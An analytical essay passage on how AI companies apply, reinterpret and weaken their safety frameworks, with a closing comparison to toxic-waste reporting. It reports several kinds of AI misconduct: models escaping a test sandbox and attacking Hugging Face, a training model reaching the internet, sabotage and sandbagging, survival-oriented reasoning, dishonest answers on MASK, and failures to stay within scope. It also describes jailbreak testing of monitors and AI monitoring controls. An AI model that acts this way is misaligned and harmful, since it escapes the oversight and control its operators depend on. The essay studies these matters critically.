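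In the same revision, Google also removed a number from its threshold for speeding up AI research. The February version gave the example of doubling the recent pace of progress, but the September version refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google also dropped a threshold for models that drastically cut the cost of attacking organisations with weak security. Such a model might still cross the remaining threshold if the attacks did enough harm in total.

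Two months later, Google published its results for Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's older set, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. That put it above the alert level, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached. On a newer set, it solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

The older set of challenges mostly tests single tasks, such as exploiting a known flaw, while the newer set simulates whole attacks, in which the model might have to study a network, break in, look around and break in again. Google says it expected the old set to become inadequate as models improved, so it developed the harder, more realistic one with the same outside partner. It reported both scores, and the 11 successes it counted include two in which the model found unintended shortcuts.

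The new challenges are a reasonable response to a test that was becoming less useful. But a score of zero on whole attacks is weak evidence of where a model stands against the February threshold, which concerned how much the model reduced an attacker's costs. Suppose an attack has ten stages that cost the same, and a model can complete nine of them for almost nothing. An attacker who did the tenth stage by hand would cut the total cost by about 90%, or an order of magnitude, but the model would still score zero because it hadn't finished the attack alone. Google's experts also had other evidence, including outside testers' finding that hard tasks remained difficult for the model. Google called the results on the new challenges preliminary and said it hoped to publish more details.

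Under Google's earlier framework, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks, and Google initially couldn't rule out that it had crossed the threshold itself. Under the new framework, Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert level. Yet it did notably better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions, and its score on a virology test was not significantly different. Google says the new framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". That may be true, but without results for both models under the same rules, readers can't tell how much of the change in outcome came from the new framework rather than the models' abilities. Google still kept its safeguards for these risks in place.

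Google revised the framework again in April 2026. Version 3.1 was the only version it published without a press release, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### Whether Deep Think was a new model

Google also has discretion over when a changed model needs a new assessment. Under version 3.0, it carries out a further assessment if a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

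On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that uses more computing power on difficult questions. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further safety evaluations by Google had shown the update was safe to release.

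A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), it significantly outperforms Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it.

Under the framework, however, an assessment depends on whether performance has materially increased, not on whether the underlying model is new. Deep Think's ARC-AGI-2 score was nearly three times Gemini 3 Pro's. Some of that gap may reflect the extra computing power, and ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure dangerous capabilities. But an attacker could use the extra computing power too, and Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already shown that such a mode could set off an alert.

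Google may still have kept its pledge. The clause requires it to assess a changed model but not to publish the assessment before release, and the additional evaluations may have met that requirement. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer, says in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the safety reports found the updated mode no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for its higher running cost. If so, the release probably did little harm, but users couldn't have known that on 12 February.

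The dispute was about whether the update belonged to a model Google had already assessed. Google treated it as part of that model, so it could rely on the old results. A company makes a similar choice when it decides which plants to include in its emissions account. The difficulty of setting good thresholds doesn't explain the dispute, because Google hadn't revised a threshold or replaced a test.

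### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

Most companies describe their thresholds in words, but METR notes that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. In February 2025, the company published a draft framework consisting largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. According to Gallagher, the August version ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

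A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, with a reported score of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. She replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do. Programmers who let a model change important software also have at least as much reason to want honest reports from it as people who ask it everyday questions.

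xAI broke its pledge unless the limit had a written exception for coding models. If there was an exception, xAI technically complied but left out a kind of model for which honesty is important. Either way, the limit was only a week old, so xAI was not correcting an early guess in light of experience.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score that Gallagher describes as "just below the threshold". She calls it an "honesty rate of 49%", but probably means the rate of dishonest answers, since she says the model stayed within the limit. On that reading, xAI met its limit with a model that gave dishonest answers almost half the time.

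A result so close to the limit is also weak evidence that the model's true rate was below it. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true rate of 50% would score 49% or less about a quarter of the time by chance. With a fixed limit, a company can also benefit from a very small change, as cigarette makers did with the "low tar" class, though there is no evidence that xAI trained the model to do well on MASK. The numerical limit had one clear advantage over Google's wording, because outsiders could see at once that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded it.

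xAI also left itself room to ignore the numbers. METR quotes the company's description of the framework as setting out thresholds and procedures "that xAI may utilize" to manage risk.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

A company can also stop tracking a risk. OpenAI's original framework, published in December 2023, covered persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category and kept three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

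OpenAI's new framework explains why the company no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would deal with persuasion through other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

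OpenAI made this revision openly and gave a reason that has some merit. Political manipulation usually works gradually, and it's hard to tell when it becomes a catastrophe. But OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same revision that removed the category, so it wasn't applying an established rule. Its other policies also have no equivalent of the framework's promise to hold back a model that reaches a given capability level until the safeguards are sufficient.

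Five months later, Google made the opposite decision and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It called the threshold exploratory but still tested it. In a study with 610 participants, some talked to a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards arguing for one side. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it didn't come near the alert level. The experiment shows that a company can measure the capability and set an alert for it, though not that persuasion can cause harm on the scale OpenAI requires.

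### Whether the models that attacked Hugging Face were "Critical"

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyber capabilities, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks "of all severity levels" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

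During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, two OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get from a closed test environment to the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. Several AI safety experts told Nolan (2026) that the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical capability threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if this didn't meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

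OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models met the definition, and said it was conducting a review. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not mention the unreleased model from the attack or explain how the attack had affected the assessment.

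Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition put the models at Critical. But he saw room for dispute because the phrase "of all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the models used, such as ones that give an attacker control of an operating system's core.

That objection applies only to the first condition. The second doesn't mention severity, and the models had attacked an outside company without a human directing each step. To show that the models didn't meet the second condition, OpenAI would have to argue that the strategy wasn't new, that Hugging Face wasn't well protected, or that one successful attack doesn't demonstrate the general ability. Each of these is arguable, since the framework doesn't define "novel" or "hardened". The critics therefore had a strong but not conclusive case.

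This is another dispute about how a company applied its threshold. OpenAI hadn't changed its definition of Critical since April 2025, and the attack was, if anything, more realistic than a laboratory test.

### OpenAI designates Astra as Critical

OpenAI reached a different conclusion about its next model, Astra, which it says was not involved in the attack. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Astra being Critical, and paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this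 as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, making it the company's first model to reach that level. Besides benchmark scores, OpenAI cited expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. These results are close to the kind of evidence Johnson had thought the first condition might require.

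The designation shows that a threshold can affect what a company does. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and publicly admitted that it had built a model with a capability it had defined as extremely dangerous. A company interested only in appearing safe could have argued about the meaning of "many" or "hardened" instead.

But OpenAI also decided when the designation took effect and when the safeguards were good enough. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical. It announced the designation and declared the safeguards sufficient for release at the same time, then began releasing the model two days later. The formal designation therefore didn't stop any ongoing work, although OpenAI had applied some of the consequences in advance. OpenAI had also continued smaller-scale training throughout, which is hard to reconcile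 with a promise to "halt further development" if the promise applied as soon as Critical became likely. The framework is unclear on whether it did.

OpenAI has announced that it will revise its framework to cover training as well as release, and to reflect what future models can do. The case for this revision is strong because the Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do serious damage before it is released.

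### The pressure to decide that a model falls short

Holden Karnofsky helped design the safety framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an account that Gallagher quotes, he says the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, it would have had to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls under this pressure.

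His description of the pressure is credible because it is awkward for the company, though he was also explaining why Anthropic had abandoned its stricter commitments. His view that nobody gave in to the pressure is harder to check. People under pressure may sincerely find the convenient answer more convincing, and the evidence is often ambiguous enough to support either conclusion. Decisions that each seem reasonable could still be biased in the same direction.

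The pressure to judge that a model is below a threshold grows with the consequences of crossing it, so the strictest promises may produce the least reliable judgements. OpenAI's decision on Astra fits this pattern, since the company could declare the model Critical and still release it that week. A single case is weak evidence, and OpenAI had already accepted several weeks of delay. But if the pattern is real, a company that wants its staff to judge models honestly has a reason to reduce the consequences of crossing a threshold, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Crossing a threshold might then change very little.

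## How AI companies define the safeguards a threshold requires

A company can accept that its model has crossed a capability threshold and still dispute which safeguards its safety framework requires. The company that wrote the framework usually decides what those requirements mean. The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026.

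### What OpenAI had promised for a High model

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High. But the model had passed the marks OpenAI had set on all three of its hacking tests, so the company couldn't rule out that the model was High and applied the High rules as a precaution.

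Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, those rules include safeguards against misuse, which stop people from using a model to cause harm, and safeguards against misalignment, which protect against a model causing harm by itself, for instance by sabotaging research or disabling the systems that monitor it. The dispute was about whether the misalignment safeguards applied only to models with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Four passages that OpenAI wrote in 2025 are relevant to that question.

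| Part of the framework | What it contains | Which reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required for High cyber capability | Protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | High cyber capability is enough |
| Risks of High cyber capability | A warning about models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | The model must also be autonomous |
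| Response to long-range autonomy | A misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any category | Either, depending on whether the model must first have the autonomy |
| Ways to show that the misalignment risk is low | Tests showing that the model can't act autonomously | High cyber capability is enough, and lack of autonomy is something to prove in the report |

### "In conjunction with"

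In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous". It said the framework could seem to require safeguards against misalignment for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so it concluded that the requirement didn't apply.

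OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes command-line tasks. It had monitored its employees' use of Codex models for five months, but only by reviewing activity afterwards. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment.

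The company couldn't rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed the model did. It also couldn't reliably measure the model's long-range autonomy, but it assumed the model lacked that capability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, the safeguards would have applied even under its own reading of the framework.

OpenAI may still have been right about the model. GPT-5.3-Codex failed three of 15 simulated network attacks, including the one that tested whether it could avoid realistic defences. Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of the challenges. But OpenAI also wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours on difficult tasks.

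Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models and human experts. It scored 0.88 out of 1, against 0.66 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage and had not tested whether the model could hide the sabotage under realistic monitoring. The model rarely deceived anyone without being asked, though it sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests and reasoned about "optimizing for survival". Apollo warned that its results might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument for skipping the safeguards was largely of that kind.

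### The complaint and the reply

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards it had promised. The group argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Even if the rules were unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

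OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the model had gone through its full testing and governance process. It said the proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher says that Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI safety researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

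The critics' reading fits the framework's text better, though OpenAI's has some basis because the framework mentions autonomy when it describes the risk. The requirement itself contains no condition about autonomy, and the framework lists lack of autonomy among the claims a company can make to show that its safeguards are sufficient. If a model without autonomy needed no safeguards report, OpenAI would have had little reason to explain how to argue in one that a model lacks autonomy. OpenAI could have followed the critics' reading by writing a report and making that argument in it, but the argument would have relied on tests it didn't consider robust.

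OpenAI explained this condition only after a model had triggered the requirement, and the explanation removed the requirement for that model. This does not show that the company invented its interpretation so it could release the model, because people who write a rule can sincerely remember a condition they failed to include.

### How strong a safeguard has to be

OpenAI accepted that it needed safeguards against misuse. Its framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but deciding whether they do takes a lot of judgement, and OpenAI itself makes that decision.

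OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, and restricted or banned accounts that looked dangerous. It hired testers to attack the monitor meant to block dangerous answers. They spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods that could get past the monitor on all six forbidden requests in a set, and submitted 21 candidates. Six worked completely, and another 14 worked on at least four requests. OpenAI decided the findings were not serious enough to delay the release and said it would fix the weaknesses.

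The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. The jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of the forbidden cyber requests OpenAI supplied, with up to 200 attempts allowed per request.

OpenAI argued that finding such jailbreaks takes skill, that it could still detect people who used them, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. This reasonably supports using several layers of protection, since the testers had attacked only one of them. But "sufficiently" has no fixed meaning here. OpenAI published a minimum for the monitor's first stage, which has to catch at least 90% of content related to cybersecurity, but it defended its decision on jailbreaks without a numerical standard. A company could truthfully report having the required safeguards whether they stopped most attackers or only unskilled ones.

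### How SB 53 turns wording into law

Before 2026, a dispute like this would mainly have damaged OpenAI's reputation. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

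The meaning of "in conjunction with" could therefore decide whether OpenAI broke the law. The ban on misleading statements might also apply. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its system card that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". If those included safeguards against misalignment, that statement was wrong.

SB 53 lets companies rewrite their promises. As the Midas Project's founder described the law, a company must adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it, but can change it as needed. A company that wants to do less can therefore amend its framework before a release. The law also makes a precise and demanding promise legally riskier than a vague one. The penalties are small for a company the size of OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion when Gallagher gave the maximum as $1 million per violation.

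The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the Midas Project's complaint, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case could end without settling the Midas Project's complaint, which concerns what OpenAI's framework required in February rather than whether the company lost control of its models in the summer.

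### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was then a set of "if-then" commitments: if a model gained a given capability, Anthropic would apply a given safeguard or pause. But Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. It defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, so the legally enforceable promises were vague while the detailed ones stayed in the voluntary RSP.

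Gallagher considers this an exercise in minimising commitments. The arrangement does resemble a narrowed boundary, since the law covers fewer promises than the public might assume. One defence is that a company may stop making ambitious promises if each one creates a legal risk, whereas a separate voluntary policy lets it aim higher than it is prepared to guarantee. That defence works only if the company takes the voluntary policy seriously, and Anthropic removed that policy's central promise about two months later.

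OpenAI published a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the Midas Project's complaint. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how the company's practices align with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it and the Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices", and that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires and define catastrophic risk differently.

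The Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for severe harm than SB 53 does, so an incident that killed 60 people could fall under the law but outside the framework. This gave OpenAI a good reason to write something in addition to the framework. It is less clear whether California could still enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, though the word "together" might help the state argue that it could.

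### Anthropic's changes to its own policy

Anthropic's RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protection at each higher level. In May 2025, shortly before releasing its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard. Version 2.2 of the policy no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders who already had access to the systems handling a model's weights, the files that make up a trained model. The new standard may have been more realistic, since stopping a trusted employee is much harder than stopping an outside hacker. But Anthropic kept the label "ASL-3" even though the standard now required less protection.

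The first version of the policy, from 2023, had also promised to define ASL-4 before Anthropic had models at ASL-3. When the company put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, it still hadn't fully defined ASL-4's requirements. The point of defining safeguards in advance is to choose them before the company knows how much they will cost or which product they will delay. A company that waits until a model is nearly ready has a strong reason to choose safeguards it already has or can soon build.

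Version 3.0, released in February 2026, went further and dropped the commitment to pause development if Anthropic couldn't meet its own safety requirements. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A second reason is the pressure, described by Karnofsky, to find that models fell short of the thresholds.

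The argument about competitors has some merit. If one company stops and the others carry on, the dangerous models still get built, and the company that cared most about safety has less influence over them. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic first made the promise. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns.

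Anthropic openly abandoned the pause, publishing the change and giving its reasons. It could instead have claimed to have kept the old promise under a new definition, by deciding that its safeguards were adequate. The narrowing of ASL-3 is closer to redefinition. The policy has also kept its name, so anyone who remembers the RSP as a promise to stop could easily assume it still is one, much as chicken buyers could miss the change from "no antibiotics ever" to the narrower claim.

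### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

OpenAI had made its safeguards depend partly on competitors almost a year earlier. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework allows it to change the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It can then adjust its requirements only if:

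- it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) slightly overstated the change in OpenAI's policy. It reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". But under the old framework, OpenAI repeated its capability tests on a model with the safeguards in place, so a very capable model could still be rated medium. And the new clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but not remove them.

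The bigger weakness is that the clause sets a relative minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 40%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 50% and still be more protective than the rival. It could argue that this adds little risk, because attackers can already use the other model. If several companies reasoned this way, the least careful one would determine how much protection the others had to provide.

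The rival's release works like the baseline for a carbon credit. The more danger already exists without OpenAI's model, the smaller the model's contribution looks. The underlying idea is sound, since strict safeguards do less good when an equivalent model is available without them. The clause is also better designed than a private decision to match competitors, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used it. But OpenAI itself makes the crucial judgement about overall risk, at a time when strict safeguards would lose it customers.

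### When OpenAI did stop

What OpenAI did in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that these policies can disrupt a company's work. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. The two-week training pause and the delay to its largest planned run followed.

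The attack also showed why the February dispute mattered. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Following the critics' reading of the framework might not have prevented the attack, since the disputed clause concerns large-scale internal deployment and the attack happened during a test. But safeguards against misalignment are meant to prevent this kind of failure, and OpenAI's own judgement of what a model could do proved a poor reason to leave them out.

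OpenAI then required monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. In its August statement, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. When the company replayed records of the attack, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was an easy test because the designers already knew what to look for.

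On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and contact an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

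OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

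OpenAI lost time and money through these decisions, so they were more than changes on paper. How far the written pledge caused them is less clear. The framework required stronger safeguards for a model that might be Critical, which explains some of the restrictions in August. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also fits the framework's requirement to address misalignment risk before releasing a High or Critical model. But the September pause followed a security failure, and no clause required OpenAI to stop all training of its most capable models when one of them got onto the internet.

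In February, OpenAI interpreted its framework in a way that let it do less, but from August it did more than the text clearly required. The main difference was that its models had by then attacked another company. The public and politicians were watching, and OpenAI's own staff had seen the danger was real. A written threshold probably made stopping easier to justify, but the incidents seem to have mattered more than the wording.

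Anthropic also slowed down after giving up its promise to pause. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. A company can therefore pause without a pledge, but if its policy doesn't require a pause, outsiders have no promise to cite when it decides against one.

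### The unfinished rewrite

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. It then designated Astra as Critical without having published an update. OpenAI didn't break a promise, because it had stated only an expectation, but it worked out the safeguards for its most dangerous level after a model had already reached that level, much as Anthropic did with ASL-4.

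On 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise its safety framework. On 28 September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for safety cases, or structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue. OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical under its safety framework. By late November, OpenAI had described its new practices in more detail but had apparently not published a new version of the framework.

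The new practices go well beyond what OpenAI said in February its framework required. It now monitors every internal deployment in which a frontier model uses tools, whether or not the model has long-range autonomy. If it keeps doing so, the original dispute will matter much less in practice. But until the clause changes, OpenAI could return to reviewing activity afterwards and still say it was following the framework as it had always understood it.

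Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have since proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each in a series of shared thresholds. They want the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor a model. Shared rules would address Anthropic's objection to stopping alone and make it harder for a company to reinterpret its own wording after a model has crossed a threshold. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the rules.

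## Checks that separate real change from paper compliance

When a firm changes a definition and then reports progress, the first thing to find out is what it would have reported under the old definition. The reported change has two parts:

$$N_1 - O_0 = (O_1 - O_0) + (N_1 - O_1)$$

Here $O_0$ is the earlier figure, $O_1$ is the later figure under the old definition, and $N_1$ is the later figure under the new one. The first bracket is the change the firm would have reported under the old definition. The second is the effect of the new definition.

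Suppose a plant reports 100 tonnes of toxic waste one year and 70 the next. Between the two reports, it reclassified the solvent it captures and reuses as part of its production process, so that solvent no longer counts as waste. If it reused 25 tonnes in the second year, its waste under the old definition was 95 tonnes, and 25 of the 30 tonnes it reported cutting came from the new definition.

The second step is to look for a quantity that doesn't depend on the firm's own measure, such as biomarkers in smokers, antibiotic sales or forest loss in comparison areas. This is needed because a measure can mislead even when its definition stays fixed. American cigarette makers used the same machine test for decades, and its readings fell much further than the amount smokers inhaled.

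### Toxic waste reports in the United States

A 1986 law requires American manufacturers to tell the public each year, through the Toxics Release Inventory, how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The law doesn't require them to release less, and most of the releases are legal. Companies have often used the figures to claim credit for cuts. According to a campaign leaflet on the website MapCruzin, the Chemical Manufacturers Association said its members had reduced their reported releases by 35% between 1987 and 1990. The leaflet asked whether such cuts were "phantom reductions".

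Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?*, used a telephone survey by the Hampshire Research Institute to investigate whether reported reductions reflected less physical waste. The survey concentrated on plants that had reported large changes. A plant might have changed its operations or made fewer goods, both of which reduce physical waste, or it might have reclassified its recycling, which reduces only the reported amount. The inventory can show the same fall in all three cases, so someone has to ask the plant's staff what happened. The survey relied on staff to remember correctly and answer candidly, and plants with large changes may not be typical of the rest.

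Graham and Miller's *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (2001) tracks releases using a fixed list of chemicals and industries. It leaves out every chemical that had joined or left the main list since 1988, and the industries that first reported in 1998. Releases measured this way fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, so a changing list can't explain the fall. But "releases" covers only waste that goes directly into the environment, about 10% of the total. Plants recycle, treat or burn most of the rest. Between 1991 and 1999, releases fell by 28% while total waste rose by 5%. Manufacturing output grew by 48% over the same years, so waste per unit of output fell by about 29%. A company with these results could therefore call them a success or a failure, depending on whether it had promised to cut releases, total waste or waste per unit of output.

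A physical fall in pollution can also have little to do with a company's environmental efforts. Graham and Miller found that three pulp and paper plants accounted for 40% of the reduction in discharges to surface water since 1988. One had closed, another had cut production because of weak demand, and the third had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

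EPA's announcement of the 2004 figures shows why restatement is useful. The agency highlighted a small fall in toxic pollution, but its analysis attributed the fall mainly to new reporting standards for mining, which had cut the industry's reported pollution by 14%. Without the new standards, the total would have risen slightly, according to OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions*.

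Many of the cuts in the inventory were probably real, though. EPA estimated that the average project to reduce waste at its source cut a plant's chemical releases by 16% in the project's first year, after accounting for outsourcing, new regulations and changes in what plants produced.

### Pledges to do what firms were already doing

A firm can also keep a pledge by promising something it was going to do anyway. Restatement won't reveal this, because the firm hasn't changed any definition. Researchers asked whether firms would have acted without their pledges, a question known as additionality in carbon credits, when they studied the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership that England's Department of Health launched in 2011. Companies and other organisations chose from a list of voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work, and 781 organisations had joined by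 April 2015.

Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, examined six of the food pledges. Food businesses made up 95% of the signatories. The researchers read the signatories' plans for meeting their pledges and judged whether each proposed action was a result of the Deal. Two people rated each plan separately, then compared ratings and brought in a third if they disagreed.

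| Judgement | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probably a result of the Deal | 82 | 26% |
| Possibly a result of the Deal | 116 | 37% |
| Already finished or under way | 114 | 37% |

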